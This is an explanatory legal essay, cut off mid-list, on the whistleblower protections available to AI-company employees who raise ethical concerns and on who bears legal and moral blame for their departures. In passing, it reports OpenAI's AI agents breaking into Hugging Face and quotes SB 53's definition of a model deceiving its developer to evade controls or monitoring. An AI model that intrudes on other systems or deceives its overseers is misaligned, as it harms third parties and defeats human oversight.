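# Legal liability and moral responsibility when employees leave AI companies after raising ethical concerns

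## How employment ends, and what liability and responsibility mean

Employees of AI companies who object to a product on ethical grounds sometimes leave or lose their jobs, which raises questions of legal liability and moral responsibility. A person or company is legally liable if someone they injured can enforce a remedy against them under the law. They are morally responsible if they can justifiably be blamed or praised for what they did, whether or not a law applies. Most of the disputes so far have arisen in California, so California and US federal law decide most of the legal questions.

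Suppose Ruth is a researcher at an AI company in San Francisco. One Monday she emails her manager and two executives about a companion chatbot that the company plans to launch that month. She writes that her tests suggest lonely users come to depend on it, and that she does not see how she can stay if it launches unchanged. The next Monday she cannot log in to her laptop. The head of human resources has written to accept her resignation and to offer severance pay if she promises not to criticise the company.

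Some questions that Ruth, or a lawyer, or a colleague who liked her, might ask:

- Did she resign, or did the company fire her?
- Does the law protect an email like hers?
- Did the company act because of the email, or would it have let her go anyway?
- If she signs, what does she give up?
- If she sues and wins, who pays?
- Did anyone treat her wrongly, whatever a court would say, and if so, who?
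- Did she herself do the right thing?

### The at-will rule and its exceptions

Ruth starts from a weak position because US employment is usually at will: either side may end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. In California this rule is statutory. Under section 2922 of the Labor Code, a job with no specified term may end "at the will of either party on notice to the other" (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*). If a worker has no written contract, the employer can generally fire them for good cause, bad cause or no cause (Muhl, 2001, *The employment-at-will doctrine*). Defenders of the rule point out that the worker is equally free to quit. Critics reply that a company rarely needs any one worker as badly as that worker needs the salary. In Britain and most of Europe, an employer normally needs a fair reason to dismiss someone, though in Britain the worker must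 first serve a qualifying period.

The American rule has exceptions, and a worker in Ruth's position needs one of them.

Some come from statutes that forbid employers to act for certain reasons, such as a worker's age or a worker's report of certain hazards or violations.

Others come from contract. A company and a worker may agree, even without writing it down, that the job will end only for good cause. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the California Supreme Court explained that judges can infer such an agreement from the employer's personnel policies, the worker's length of service, assurances of continued employment and the practice of the industry. Guz had worked for Bechtel, an engineering company, for more than twenty years, with raises, promotions and good reviews, but the court held that long and successful service cannot create the promise by itself. Judges must also weigh any line in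 the handbook saying that employment is at will, though it does not decide the matter. The National Conference of State Legislatures counts 41 states and the District of Columbia that recognise implied contracts, and warns that plaintiffs may find them hard to prove. Few people at AI start-ups have worked there for nearly as long as Guz worked at Bechtel. Ruth would do better to look for a written policy that the company does not punish people for raising safety concerns, and even then she would have to show that both sides understood it as a binding promise.

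The last group of exceptions is based on public policy. Judges in many states let a worker sue when the reason for the firing violates a policy already recognised in law. NCSL reproduces four categories from a draft by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that restates the law. An employer may not fire someone for refusing to do what state law prohibits (lying under oath, say), for reporting a violation of the law, for acting in the public interest, or for exercising a statutory right such as claiming workers' compensation. Ruth did not refuse an illegal order or report a violation. Her email could be described as acting in the public interest, but the examples given for that category are recognised civic duties, namely jury duty and joining the National Guard. A judge would probably want more from her than a sincere belief that the public would be better off.

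In *Guz*, the California Supreme Court held that an at-will employer may act "peremptorily, arbitrarily, or inconsistently", without prior warning, fair procedures or objective evaluation, unless the two sides have agreed otherwise. A firing is therefore not unlawful merely because it is unfair. The court rejected the general duty of fairness that some courts had once read into every job.

### Four ways to leave

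A job can end when the employer dismisses the worker (discharge) or cuts the position (layoff), when the worker quits (resignation), or when the two agree on terms (negotiated exit). A negotiated exit usually includes severance pay in exchange for a release, which is a signed agreement to give up legal claims. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics mainly distinguishes quits, which it treats as voluntary, from layoffs and discharges, which it treats as involuntary and initiated by the employer.

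Layoffs deserve some suspicion because a company can remove a critic by closing the critic's team. Bechtel had closed Guz's whole unit, and the California Supreme Court held that Bechtel's policies left it free to do so even if unhappiness with the unit's work had influenced the decision. AI companies also close safety teams. OpenAI had recently dissolved one of its best-known safety teams when OpenAI employees joined a public call for whistleblower protection in 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. People on such a team may have no contract claim, but they might still have a retaliation claim, since retaliation law covers layoffs as well as firings.

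A departure can also be mislabeled as a resignation or a dismissal. California's most detailed official tests for distinguishing the two come from the Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits. These tests do not decide retaliation claims, but they show what to look for. Under California EDD's *Voluntary Quit VQ 5*, the classification depends on who was the "moving party", the person who set off the chain of events that ended the job. California EDD's *Voluntary Quit VQ 135* covers less clear cases. If a worker must choose between resigning and being dismissed, the department treats the exit as a discharge. If she quits because she expects dismissal, before the employer has taken any step, she has resigned. When she gives notice and the employer sends her home early, the exit becomes a discharge if she loses wages but remains a resignation if the company pays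 her up to the date she chose.

Sometimes nobody can say whether a worker quit or was fired. In one appeal that the department cites, a worker recalled the company president telling him that they "should part company". Soon afterwards the worker said he was leaving and cleared his desk. He thought the president had fired him, but the employer thought he had quit. The appeals board held that both mistakes were reasonable and that neither side had been the moving party.

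Ruth's email gave no date and did not include the words "I resign". It was close to a conditional resignation, a statement that one will leave unless certain demands are met, and the company chose to treat it as a resignation. Google and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru disagreed over much the same point in 2020.

Whether an employee resigned or was fired affects what they can challenge in law. KFGO, an American radio station, summarised two departures from OpenAI in a single week of early 2026. One researcher quit over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could manipulate users. In the other case, which the station took from the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex; she called that "absolutely false". The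 researcher may well have had the stronger public platform, but she has no firing to challenge unless the company had made her job intolerable. The executive can challenge her firing, and she and OpenAI dispute the reason for it.

### What a retaliation claim needs

Retaliation is harm an employer does to a worker because the worker did something the law protects. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates complaints of it under 25 federal statutes, and OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) sets out four elements that all of them share:

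- Protected activity: the worker made a report, refusal or complaint for which the law forbids punishment, such as reporting a potential violation or refusing to perform illegal work.
- Employer knowledge: someone who made or influenced the decision knew of that activity, or suspected it.
- Adverse action: the employer did something that would discourage a reasonable employee from speaking up, such as firing, demotion, a pay cut or blacklisting.
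- A causal link: the employer acted because of the protected activity, though statutes differ on how strong the link must be.

Three of these look promising for Ruth. The executives received her email, so they knew. If a court accepts that she never resigned, she suffered an adverse action. The one-week gap at least suggests a link. Protected activity is harder for her to show, because she wrote about dependent users and not about a broken law.

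One lawsuit shows how a plaintiff may try to get around this. Devin Kim, an engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued it and its parent SpaceX in a California court in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safety mechanisms Kim pressed for and then abruptly fired him just before he was to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Neither company had responded when the story ran. Kim says that xAI's chatbot, Grok, was dangerous, and also that he complained that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts by the company, from fomenting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. This presents his safety concern as a warning about lawbreaking, which is much closer to what the law protects.

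### Why liability and responsibility come apart

If Ruth's email had said that the chatbot collected children's data in breach of a privacy statute, and her manager had fired her for it out of anger at a possible delay, she would probably have a claim. If the manager fired her out of the same anger for the email she actually sent, she may have no claim at all. Yet it is hard to see why the manager would deserve less blame in the second case. The cases differ only in whether legislators and judges have chosen to protect that kind of report, which the manager may never have considered.

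Legal liability can also extend further than moral responsibility. The reasonable belief standard in many whistleblower laws protects a mistaken report if a reasonable person with the same facts could have made it. So a company can be right about its product and still be liable for punishing the employee who mistakenly reported a problem. It can also be liable when the person who signed the dismissal did nothing shameful. Under OSHA's definition, it is enough that someone who influenced the decision knew about the report. If Ruth's manager hid the email and told an executive that her work was poor, the executive might deserve little blame for believing it, but the manager would deserve a lot, and the company could owe Ruth money.

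A court hearing a retaliation claim asks whether the employer punished a protected act, while a person judging the matter morally asks whether the treatment was justified and who chose it. That person would also consider much that the court can ignore, such as whether anyone read Ruth's tests, whether she got a hearing, and whether the company could have moved her to other work. California law does not require an employer to take any of these steps for an at-will employee, so a company's statement that it broke no law does not settle whether its treatment of her was justified.

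Dismissing an employee who has raised objections can still be justified. If Ruth had lost the argument and then quietly sabotaged the launch, or had posted users' private conversations online to make her point, many people would accept that the company had good reason to let her go. Philosophers disagree about how far a company, as opposed to the people in it, can deserve blame.

### Why AI sharpens the difference

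In most industries the law has had decades to catch up with the harms that workers report, but it often has not caught up with those from AI. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the labour-law site OnLabor, points out that whistleblower protections generally cover only employees who report violations of law. A newer California statute goes further for some staff. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* quotes the open letter of 2024, in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind listed risks including entrenched inequality, manipulation and misinformation, and a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction. Much of that breaks no existing law, at least not until the damage is done. An employee who correctly warns of such a risk may therefore fit no recognised category of whistleblower, even if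 the harm would be far worse than the false accounts that another employee could report under existing protections.

The gap widens further because AI companies pay staff partly in equity, and a few years' worth can exceed what most people earn in decades. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company at first made his equity, worth about $1.7 million, conditional on a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it. Gantt reports that he spoke out anyway. Someone who takes the money and keeps quiet has not been fired or demoted, and may have no grounds to sue. There are still moral questions about whether a company should make so much money depend on silence, and about how much anyone can fairly expect an employee to give up.

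It can also be hard to establish why an employee was fired. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers give a different account in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups investigating how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. He says the company told him, with no details and nothing in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni says he heard that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's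 intellectual property and calls the firings pretextual, meaning that the stated reason was not the real one. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and could not get the IT staff to remove. OpenAI replied that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

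An outsider cannot tell who is right. Even if Wang did break a rule about email, she may have lost her job for another reason. OpenAI holds the evidence that could settle this, including access logs, messages between managers, and records of how it treated others who broke the same rule. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over such records, but only if the legal claim is strong enough to reach that stage. For an employee like Ruth, whose warning the law did not protect, the records may never come out, and people then have to judge the company and its managers without them.

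## Which ethical concerns existing law protects

No general US statute protects an ethical objection as such, so raising a concern is protected activity only if a particular law covers it. Each law limits which workers it protects, which subjects it covers and who must receive the concern, and nearly all also require the worker to hold a certain kind of belief. A worker who fails any one of these requirements has no claim under that law, even if she was right about the product, though another law may still cover her.

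Grace Pierce, a physician who directed medical research at Ortho Pharmaceutical, ran into this limit in a case decided in 1980. Ortho wanted to develop a liquid diarrhoea drug, partly for infants, that contained a lot of saccharin, a sweetener that some scientists then linked to cancer. Pierce thought that testing it would breach her Hippocratic oath. The New Jersey Supreme Court noted in its opinion that she did not specify any statute or regulation that the tests would violate. The court recognised, for the first time in New Jersey, a claim for firings that violate public policy, but held that Pierce did not have one. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp*, a refusal based on personal morals, or on a general reading of a professional code, does not give an at-will employee a claim.

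The judges worried that one doctor's conscience could otherwise stop any research project. They could also point out that the company would need the Food and Drug Administration's approval to test the drug on people. That reason is weaker for a chatbot, which a company can release to millions of people without such approval.

The main general laws cover the following:

| Law | Who it protects | Subject | Listener | Belief |
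|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees, private or public | Violation of a statute, rule or regulation | Government agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate or correct it | Reasonable cause to believe |
| California wrongful discharge (*Tameny*) | Employees | Breach of an important public policy found in a constitution, statute or regulation | No fixed list; internal complaints count | Reasonable suspicion |
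| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisor, or a public body (usually after telling the employer) | Reasonable belief |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and of their consolidated subsidiaries and contractors | Certain frauds, or breach of an SEC rule | Superior, internal investigator, federal agency or Congress | Reasonable belief |
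| Dodd-Frank Act | Anyone who has reported to the SEC | Violation of securities law | The SEC | Reasonable belief |
| Title VII, opposition clause | Employees and applicants, at employers with 15 or more workers | Discrimination in employment | Almost anyone | Reasonable, good-faith belief |
| National Labor Relations Act, section 7 | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors | Pay and working conditions, raised with or for co-workers | Co-workers, employer, agencies, often the public | None |

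### Reporting a violation in California

Ruth works in San Francisco, so she would start with the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024). It forbids retaliation against employees who disclose information they have "reasonable cause to believe" reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule.

The statute protects employees whether or not reporting problems is part of their job, so a company cannot defend itself by arguing that reporting risks was what it hired a safety researcher to do. An employer also may not punish someone because it thinks they might go to the authorities, even if they never do. In a 2023 case, the California Supreme Court held that the statute protects a disclosure even when the recipient already knows about the conduct, according to Faegre Drinker's *California Supreme Court*, a law firm's note on the ruling. This helps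 employees at AI companies, where executives have often heard about a risk several times before they fire the person who keeps raising it.

Section 1102.5 protects disclosures to government and law enforcement agencies, people with authority over the employee, colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the violation, and public bodies holding an inquiry. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or private safety organisations. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR. Even if he is right, the section probably would not protect what he told METR, and he would do better to rely on anything he told his managers.

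Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code also makes an exception for trade secrets. It does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who violates their confidentiality. An engineer who copies training methods as evidence of a problem may therefore lose protection that they would have kept by only describing the problem.

Refusing to take part in an activity is legally riskier than reporting it. The statute protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that "would result in" a violation, but that clause does not mention reasonable belief. A California appeals court held in 2019 that the employee must show the activity would have broken the law. An engineer who refuses to ship a feature because they misread the law could lose a case that a colleague who only reported the feature would win.

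Ruth's difficulty is what her email was about. Since January 2026, a California statute has required operators of companion chatbots to keep a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. It does not prohibit companies from making lonely adults dependent on their products. If Ruth's tests had shown that the chatbot skipped the required reminders, and her email had said so, section 1102.5 would very probably have protected her.

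### Firings that violate public policy

California judges had created a separate claim before the legislature passed the whistleblower statute. Lawyers now call it a *Tameny* claim, after the California Supreme Court's decision in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co* (1980). Tameny handled the oil company Arco's relations with independent petrol stations. He alleged that Arco pressed him to "threaten [and] cajole" the dealers into cutting their prices to a level it chose, in breach of antitrust law, and fired him after 15 years because he refused. Arco's personnel records gave incompetence as the reason. Arco conceded that an employee in his position could sue, but only for breach of contract. The court held that he could sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, because the duty not to fire someone for refusing to commit a crime comes from the law and not from the employment contract.

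Justice Clark objected in dissent that the legislature had already chosen the exceptions to at-will employment and that judges should not add more. Later decisions partly answered this objection. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998), the employee must tie the claim to a policy in a constitution or statute, or in a regulation that carries out a statute. The policy must also benefit the public at large, be fundamental, and have existed when the employer fired the employee. The court reasoned that this rule keeps judges from mistaking their own preferences for public policy and gives employers fair notice of what conduct is prohibited.

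Richard Green inspected aircraft parts for Ralee, a job similar to that of a safety tester at an AI company. He alleged that the company shipped parts to Boeing that had failed his team's inspections. He complained to managers and to its president over two years but never went to an outside agency. Ralee then closed the night shift, citing a fall in orders, and dismissed him while keeping some less experienced inspectors. The California Supreme Court let his claim go ahead.

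An AI company might try two arguments that failed for Ralee. Ralee first argued that Green had never told it that it was breaking federal law. The court held that he had given enough notice by saying the company was shipping defective parts for passenger aircraft. Ralee also argued that Green had not proved any violation, but the court held that a reasonably based suspicion was sufficient. An employee therefore does not have to cite a statute when raising a concern, though her lawyers must later identify a specific law. In an earlier case, a vague reference to the "Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms laws" had not been enough. Green's lawyers could point to federal rules on inspecting aircraft parts, but often no equivalent rule exists for a language model that has failed its evaluation.

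The tort also does not enforce a company's internal policies. Several AI developers have published policies on what they will test before releasing a model. An employee fired for saying that the company skipped a promised test would have no *Tameny* claim for that reason alone. She would need a law that makes the promise binding, as California's SB 53 now does for some promises by the largest developers, or a law that makes the false promise unlawful.

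### Turning safety concerns into reports of lawbreaking

Devin Kim's lawyers filed *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026) in Santa Clara County on 9 June. The complaint relies only on California law and has five counts: retaliation under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, retaliation under a related section, wrongful discharge, unfair competition, and breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. The last count rests on Kim's claim that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting.

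Kim alleges that he began complaining in December 2024 that safety received too few resources. He raised this with his supervisor, Jimmy Ba, and with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. In January 2025 he warned that Grok could give people usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed stronger biological-risk tests and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. He and Hendrycks also studied how Grok treated different racial groups. Kim says the results showed systematic discrimination, that he reported this in writing to the legal department in August, and that Ba received a copy. He briefed Elon Musk on Friday 12 September. The following Monday, by his account, Ba told him the safety project was "not working out" and fired him.

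Most of this describes danger and bias, so his lawyers had to connect it to laws. They offered three main connections, each with a weakness.

The first is a federal statute that forbids distributing information on making explosives or weapons of mass destruction to someone while knowing that the person intends to use it for a violent crime. Kim's theory is that xAI knew, or had reason to know, that some users had such plans. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a chatbot company knew what a particular user intended. Kim needs only reasonable cause to believe that there was a violation, which is easier to show, but xAI can reply that a general fear of misuse does not meet even this lower standard.

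For the bias complaints, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight cites a provision of California's Government Code under which no group "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI systems. The wording closely fits Kim's concern, but the provision is a statement of principle in an act mainly about how state agencies use generative AI, and xAI can argue that a private company cannot violate it. An earlier age discrimination ruling, which the California Supreme Court described in *Green*, would help xAI because it held that a statute's general statement of policy did not support a claim against an employer the statute exempted.

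Consumer protection law may be more promising. Kim says he believed xAI was misrepresenting Grok to consumers as safe, unbiased and accurate. California law prohibits false claims about a product's characteristics, whether or not any law regulates the underlying risk. A safety researcher who has seen the test results is also well placed to know whether an advertisement is false. Kim would still have to show that what he told his superiors revealed the alleged misrepresentation, rather than his lawyers noticing it later.

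Most of the people Kim told qualify as recipients under section 1102.5. Ba supervised him, Musk led the company, and Kim says he also presented his findings to the head of legal. Hendrycks, as an adviser, may not have had the authority the statute requires. No answer from xAI or SpaceX has been reported, nor has any ruling.

### New York protects warnings of danger

If Kim had worked in New York, much of this effort might have been unnecessary. New York Labor Law's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, usually known as section 740, protects an employee who discloses a practice that she reasonably believes either violates the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". An older version of the statute, which Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740* reproduces, generally required an actual violation that also created such a danger, so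 a worker who disclosed a dangerous practice could lose if the practice was legal.

The current law covers former employees and individual contractors who have no employees of their own. Covering contractors matters because the AI industry uses many of them to label data and test models. The law protects people who disclose a practice, threaten to disclose it, object to it or refuse to take part in it. Before going to a public body, an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time for a correction. She can skip that step if, for instance, the danger is imminent and serious, she reasonably believes the supervisor would destroy evidence, or the practice could endanger a minor.

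British law similarly protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a likely danger to someone's health or safety, even if the cause of the danger is legal.

Suppose Ruth had sent her email from the company's New York office. She could argue that emotional dependence harms health, and that a product with millions of users makes the danger substantial. The company would reply that the danger was not specific, because it was unclear which users would be harmed, how, and how soon. Her test results would matter much more here than how strongly she felt about the launch. Employers contest this element. In *Cueto v. Jura Pentium Inc* (New York Supreme Court, 2025), for example, the employer argued that a worker could not establish a reasonable belief that it had violated any law.

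### False statements to investors

Two federal statutes protect people who report securities violations. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a violation of federal law on fraud against shareholders. She can report to a federal agency, Congress or a superior, so an internal email is enough.

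The Act mainly covers companies whose securities are registered with the SEC or that must file regular reports with it, including subsidiaries whose results appear in the parent's consolidated accounts. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are listed, so the Act covers their US staff, including those who work on AI. Employees of a private AI developer generally lack this protection until the company's registration takes effect, even if it has announced plans to go public or has a prospectus awaiting approval. Staff at a private contractor may have some protection if they report fraud connected with their work for a listed company.

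Once a parent company's stock market listing takes effect, Sarbanes-Oxley covers the parent and any AI subsidiary in its consolidated accounts. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and, Claims Journal reported, planned to go public on 12 June, three days after Kim sued. The listing would not extend Sarbanes-Oxley protection to Kim, because xAI fired him in September 2025, when both companies were private. His complaint includes no Sarbanes-Oxley claim.

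A stock market listing also widens the range of concerns that can qualify for protection. A public company must describe its material risks to investors. If it states in its filings that it tests every model for weapons risks, an employee who knows that it skipped the tests can report that it may have made a false statement to shareholders. She would need to believe that the company was misleading investors about something important to them. Reporting only that the model is dangerous would not be enough.

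Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, used this route against Meta. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) reports his allegations that some 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that attackers were taking over 100,000 users' accounts a day. These allegations concerned privacy and security, but Baig also told the SEC that Meta had failed to inform investors about material cybersecurity risks. Meta fired him in February 2025, less than two months after he told Mark Zuckerberg that he had gone to the SEC. WhatsApp attributes his dismissal to poor performance, calls his claims distorted and disputes his job title.

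The case also followed the usual procedure, in which a worker must first complain to OSHA and can move the claim to federal court if 180 days pass without a final decision. Baig moved his claim to court in September 2025. A WhatsApp spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that the Labor Department, which includes OSHA, had dismissed his complaint. There may still have been no final decision, because an OSHA dismissal is not final while the worker's objections are pending.

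The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers larger awards and lets a worker go straight to court. Its ban on retaliation also covers companies that are not listed, which makes it useful to employees of private AI developers, because private companies can defraud investors too. But the Act protects only workers who have reported to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), Paul Somers told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him before he contacted the SEC. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that the Act did not protect him.

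Dodd-Frank does not protect an employee who reports a problem only to her company and is fired for it. Yet most people think it fair to give a company the chance to fix a problem before going to the government, and New York law generally requires employees to do so. Sarbanes-Oxley may still protect the employee if her company is listed. At a private company in California, she would depend on section 1102.5 or a *Tameny* claim.

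### Biased hiring and biased products

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Its opposition clause forbids them to punish someone for opposing a practice that Title VII makes unlawful. The clause covers complaints to a manager, human resources or an outside agency, even if the worker was mistaken, as long as they believed reasonably and in good faith that the practice was unlawful.

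AI employees can easily misjudge which complaints Title VII protects, because it is a law about employment. An engineer who tells her manager that the company's own recruiting software marks down women has opposed an employment practice. If her colleague complains that the company's image generator draws nearly every doctor as a white man, Title VII does not protect his complaint because it isn't about employment, even if he used the same statistical methods and cares just as much about equality.

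Courts made this distinction well before the current concerns about AI. In 1999 a federal appeals court in New York rejected the Title VII retaliation claim of a probationary police officer who said he had lost his job for reporting colleagues' racism towards members of the public. The court held that police treatment of citizens is not an employment practice.

In another dispute involving SpaceX, eight former employees say the company fired them for complaining about Musk's sexually charged social media posts. Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration* reports that a federal appeals court has allowed them to pursue their claims in court. The ruling did not decide whether they should win. Still, a complaint about how a chief executive behaves can readily be a complaint about the workplace, whereas Kim's complaint was about how a chatbot treated racial groups.

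Whether Title VII protects an employee who objects to biased hiring software may depend on whether the employer uses the software or sells it. Amazon scrapped a recruiting program in 2018 after finding that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", according to King & Siegel's *Dr. Timnit Gebru's Firing is a Flash Point in the Wars*. An Amazon employee who objected to the company's use of the program would have had a straightforward argument under Title VII. An employee of a company that sells such software has a harder argument, but may still have a case. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant proceed against the software company Workday on the theory that it had acted as an agent for the employers who used its screening tools. If a vendor can itself violate Title VII, a complaint about its product may also be a complaint about an unlawful employment practice.

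In California, an employee who reports other biased products may be able to rely on statutes besides Title VII. Section 1102.5 covers reports of violations of any statute, and several statutes forbid discrimination against customers. The state's Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to businesses generally, while federal laws cover lending and housing. A report that a lending model charges Black applicants more could therefore qualify. Violations are often hard to prove because the Unruh Act usually requires intentional discrimination, and a model may learn bias from data without anyone intending it. But the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. A company may dispute even that if nobody seems to have intended the bias.

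King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, applied this reasoning to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. It argued that she could have reasonably believed that Google's AI products violated civil rights or privacy laws, in which case the law would have protected her complaints. That is plausible, but the firm did not identify a particular product and statute, and it acknowledged that the law had not fully adapted to decisions made by algorithms. In an internal email, Gebru had also criticised how few women her part of Google had hired. That complaint is much closer to what Title VII protects than the research paper on language models at the centre of the dispute.

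### Complaints that employees make together

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects private-sector employees, with or without a union, who act together for "mutual aid or protection". They can complain about low pay or a rude manager, for example, without believing that anyone has broken a law.

However, the complaint must have a real connection to their interests as employees. In a 1953 case, technicians in a labour dispute with a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes. The leaflets did not mention the dispute, and the US Supreme Court held that the station could fire the technicians for disloyalty. Employees of AI companies who publicly call their company's model dangerous without connecting this to their own working conditions face the same risk.

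Whether section 7 protects a group depends largely on what the group asks for. In their open letter of 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees listed risks that seem to have little to do with anyone's terms of employment. But they also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns. Employees who jointly demand protection from dismissal are asking for a better working condition, and section 7 fits that demand fairly well. Ruth would probably get no help from it, because she wrote alone and about users.

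The Act also excludes supervisors. A supervisor is someone with authority to, for example, hire, fire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other workers, if the role requires independent judgment. The test is the person's actual authority, not their job title. Kim led a team after his promotion in December 2024, so xAI could well have argued that section 7 did not cover him. Senior safety staff may lose this protection at about the time they begin to see the most worrying information.

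### How four concerns fare

Suppose that Ruth had sent a different email to the same three people.

The case is easiest if she wrote that the company told investors the chatbot had passed safety tests the company never ran. Section 1102.5 protects her because securities fraud violates federal and state statutes and the section covers reports to a manager. Sarbanes-Oxley also protects her if the company is listed. Dodd-Frank would protect her only after she reported to the SEC. She would have strong legal protection even if the tests were trivial and no user was likely to be harmed.

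If she had written that the chatbot gave worse answers to users with foreign-sounding names, Title VII would not protect her. Her protection in California would depend on whether she could reasonably believe that the difference violated a law on how companies treat customers, or made the company's advertising false. Her claim would be stronger if the chatbot gave advice on loans or housing than if it wrote poems.

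Legal protection for warnings about physical danger varies by state and by who is at risk. New York's law protects an employee best, because she would need only a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger. In California she would look for a safety regulation to rely on, as Green did. Warnings about danger to staff are easier to bring within the law, because California separately protects complaints about unsafe workplaces. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, alleged in a federal suit in November 2025 that the company fired him after he warned that its humanoid robots could fracture a human skull. That danger, if real, would affect anyone working beside the robots. Figure AI said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

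Employees who raise concerns in health care have more rules to rely on. Traci Tamiko Eto, a former research director at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, alleges that the clinic fired her after she warned that AI systems were compromising patient privacy and research compliance. According to the OECD's *Mayo Clinic Sued for Retaliation*, she also claims that the clinic ignored federal safeguards. Minnesota's whistleblower statute protects some reports that health care falls short of a recognised national ethical standard and may put the public at risk. No comparable body of national ethical standards covers chatbots.

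Finally, Ruth might have written that the company's next model could escape human control some years from now. Section 1102.5 requires a violation, and she has none to report. A *Tameny* claim requires a policy that a legislature or agency has already adopted. New York's law covers dangers to the public, but a company would argue that a possible disaster at an unknown date is not specific. Section 7 does not protect someone who writes alone about a risk to humanity. To be protected under these general laws, she would have to find and report a narrower problem, such as a false claim in an advertisement or a prospectus about how the company controls its models.

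## Whistleblower laws written for AI

The general laws did not protect Ruth's warning that a future model might escape human control, because the company had not broken any rule. A legislature can protect reports of danger directly, as New York did for every industry. It can also impose safety duties on AI companies, so that an employee who sees a danger is more likely to have a violation to report. California's SB 53 does both. The main federal bill would protect reports of danger without adding safety duties, and the European Union protects only reports of breaches.

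### Reporting a danger under SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the California Labor Code. To be protected, an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law must meet several of the statute's definitions.

SB 53 protects an employee only if she works for a frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to qualify in January 2026. The number has probably grown since. A start-up that builds a chatbot on another company's model usually does not qualify.

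She must also be a covered employee. Section 1107, which FindLaw reproduces, defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property damage.
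- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An employee whose job includes dealing with the risk of an incident qualifies even if no incident has happened. It is unclear how many people this covers. LawAI points out that the definition could include anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights, or only the few people on a safety team who study catastrophic risks. LawAI expects most staff whose work relates to AI safety to qualify. Ruth studies whether lonely users become dependent on a chatbot, so a company would have a fair argument that she doesn't qualify.

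Finally, she must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is creating a catastrophic risk, and that this risk is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or in causing over $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

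- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
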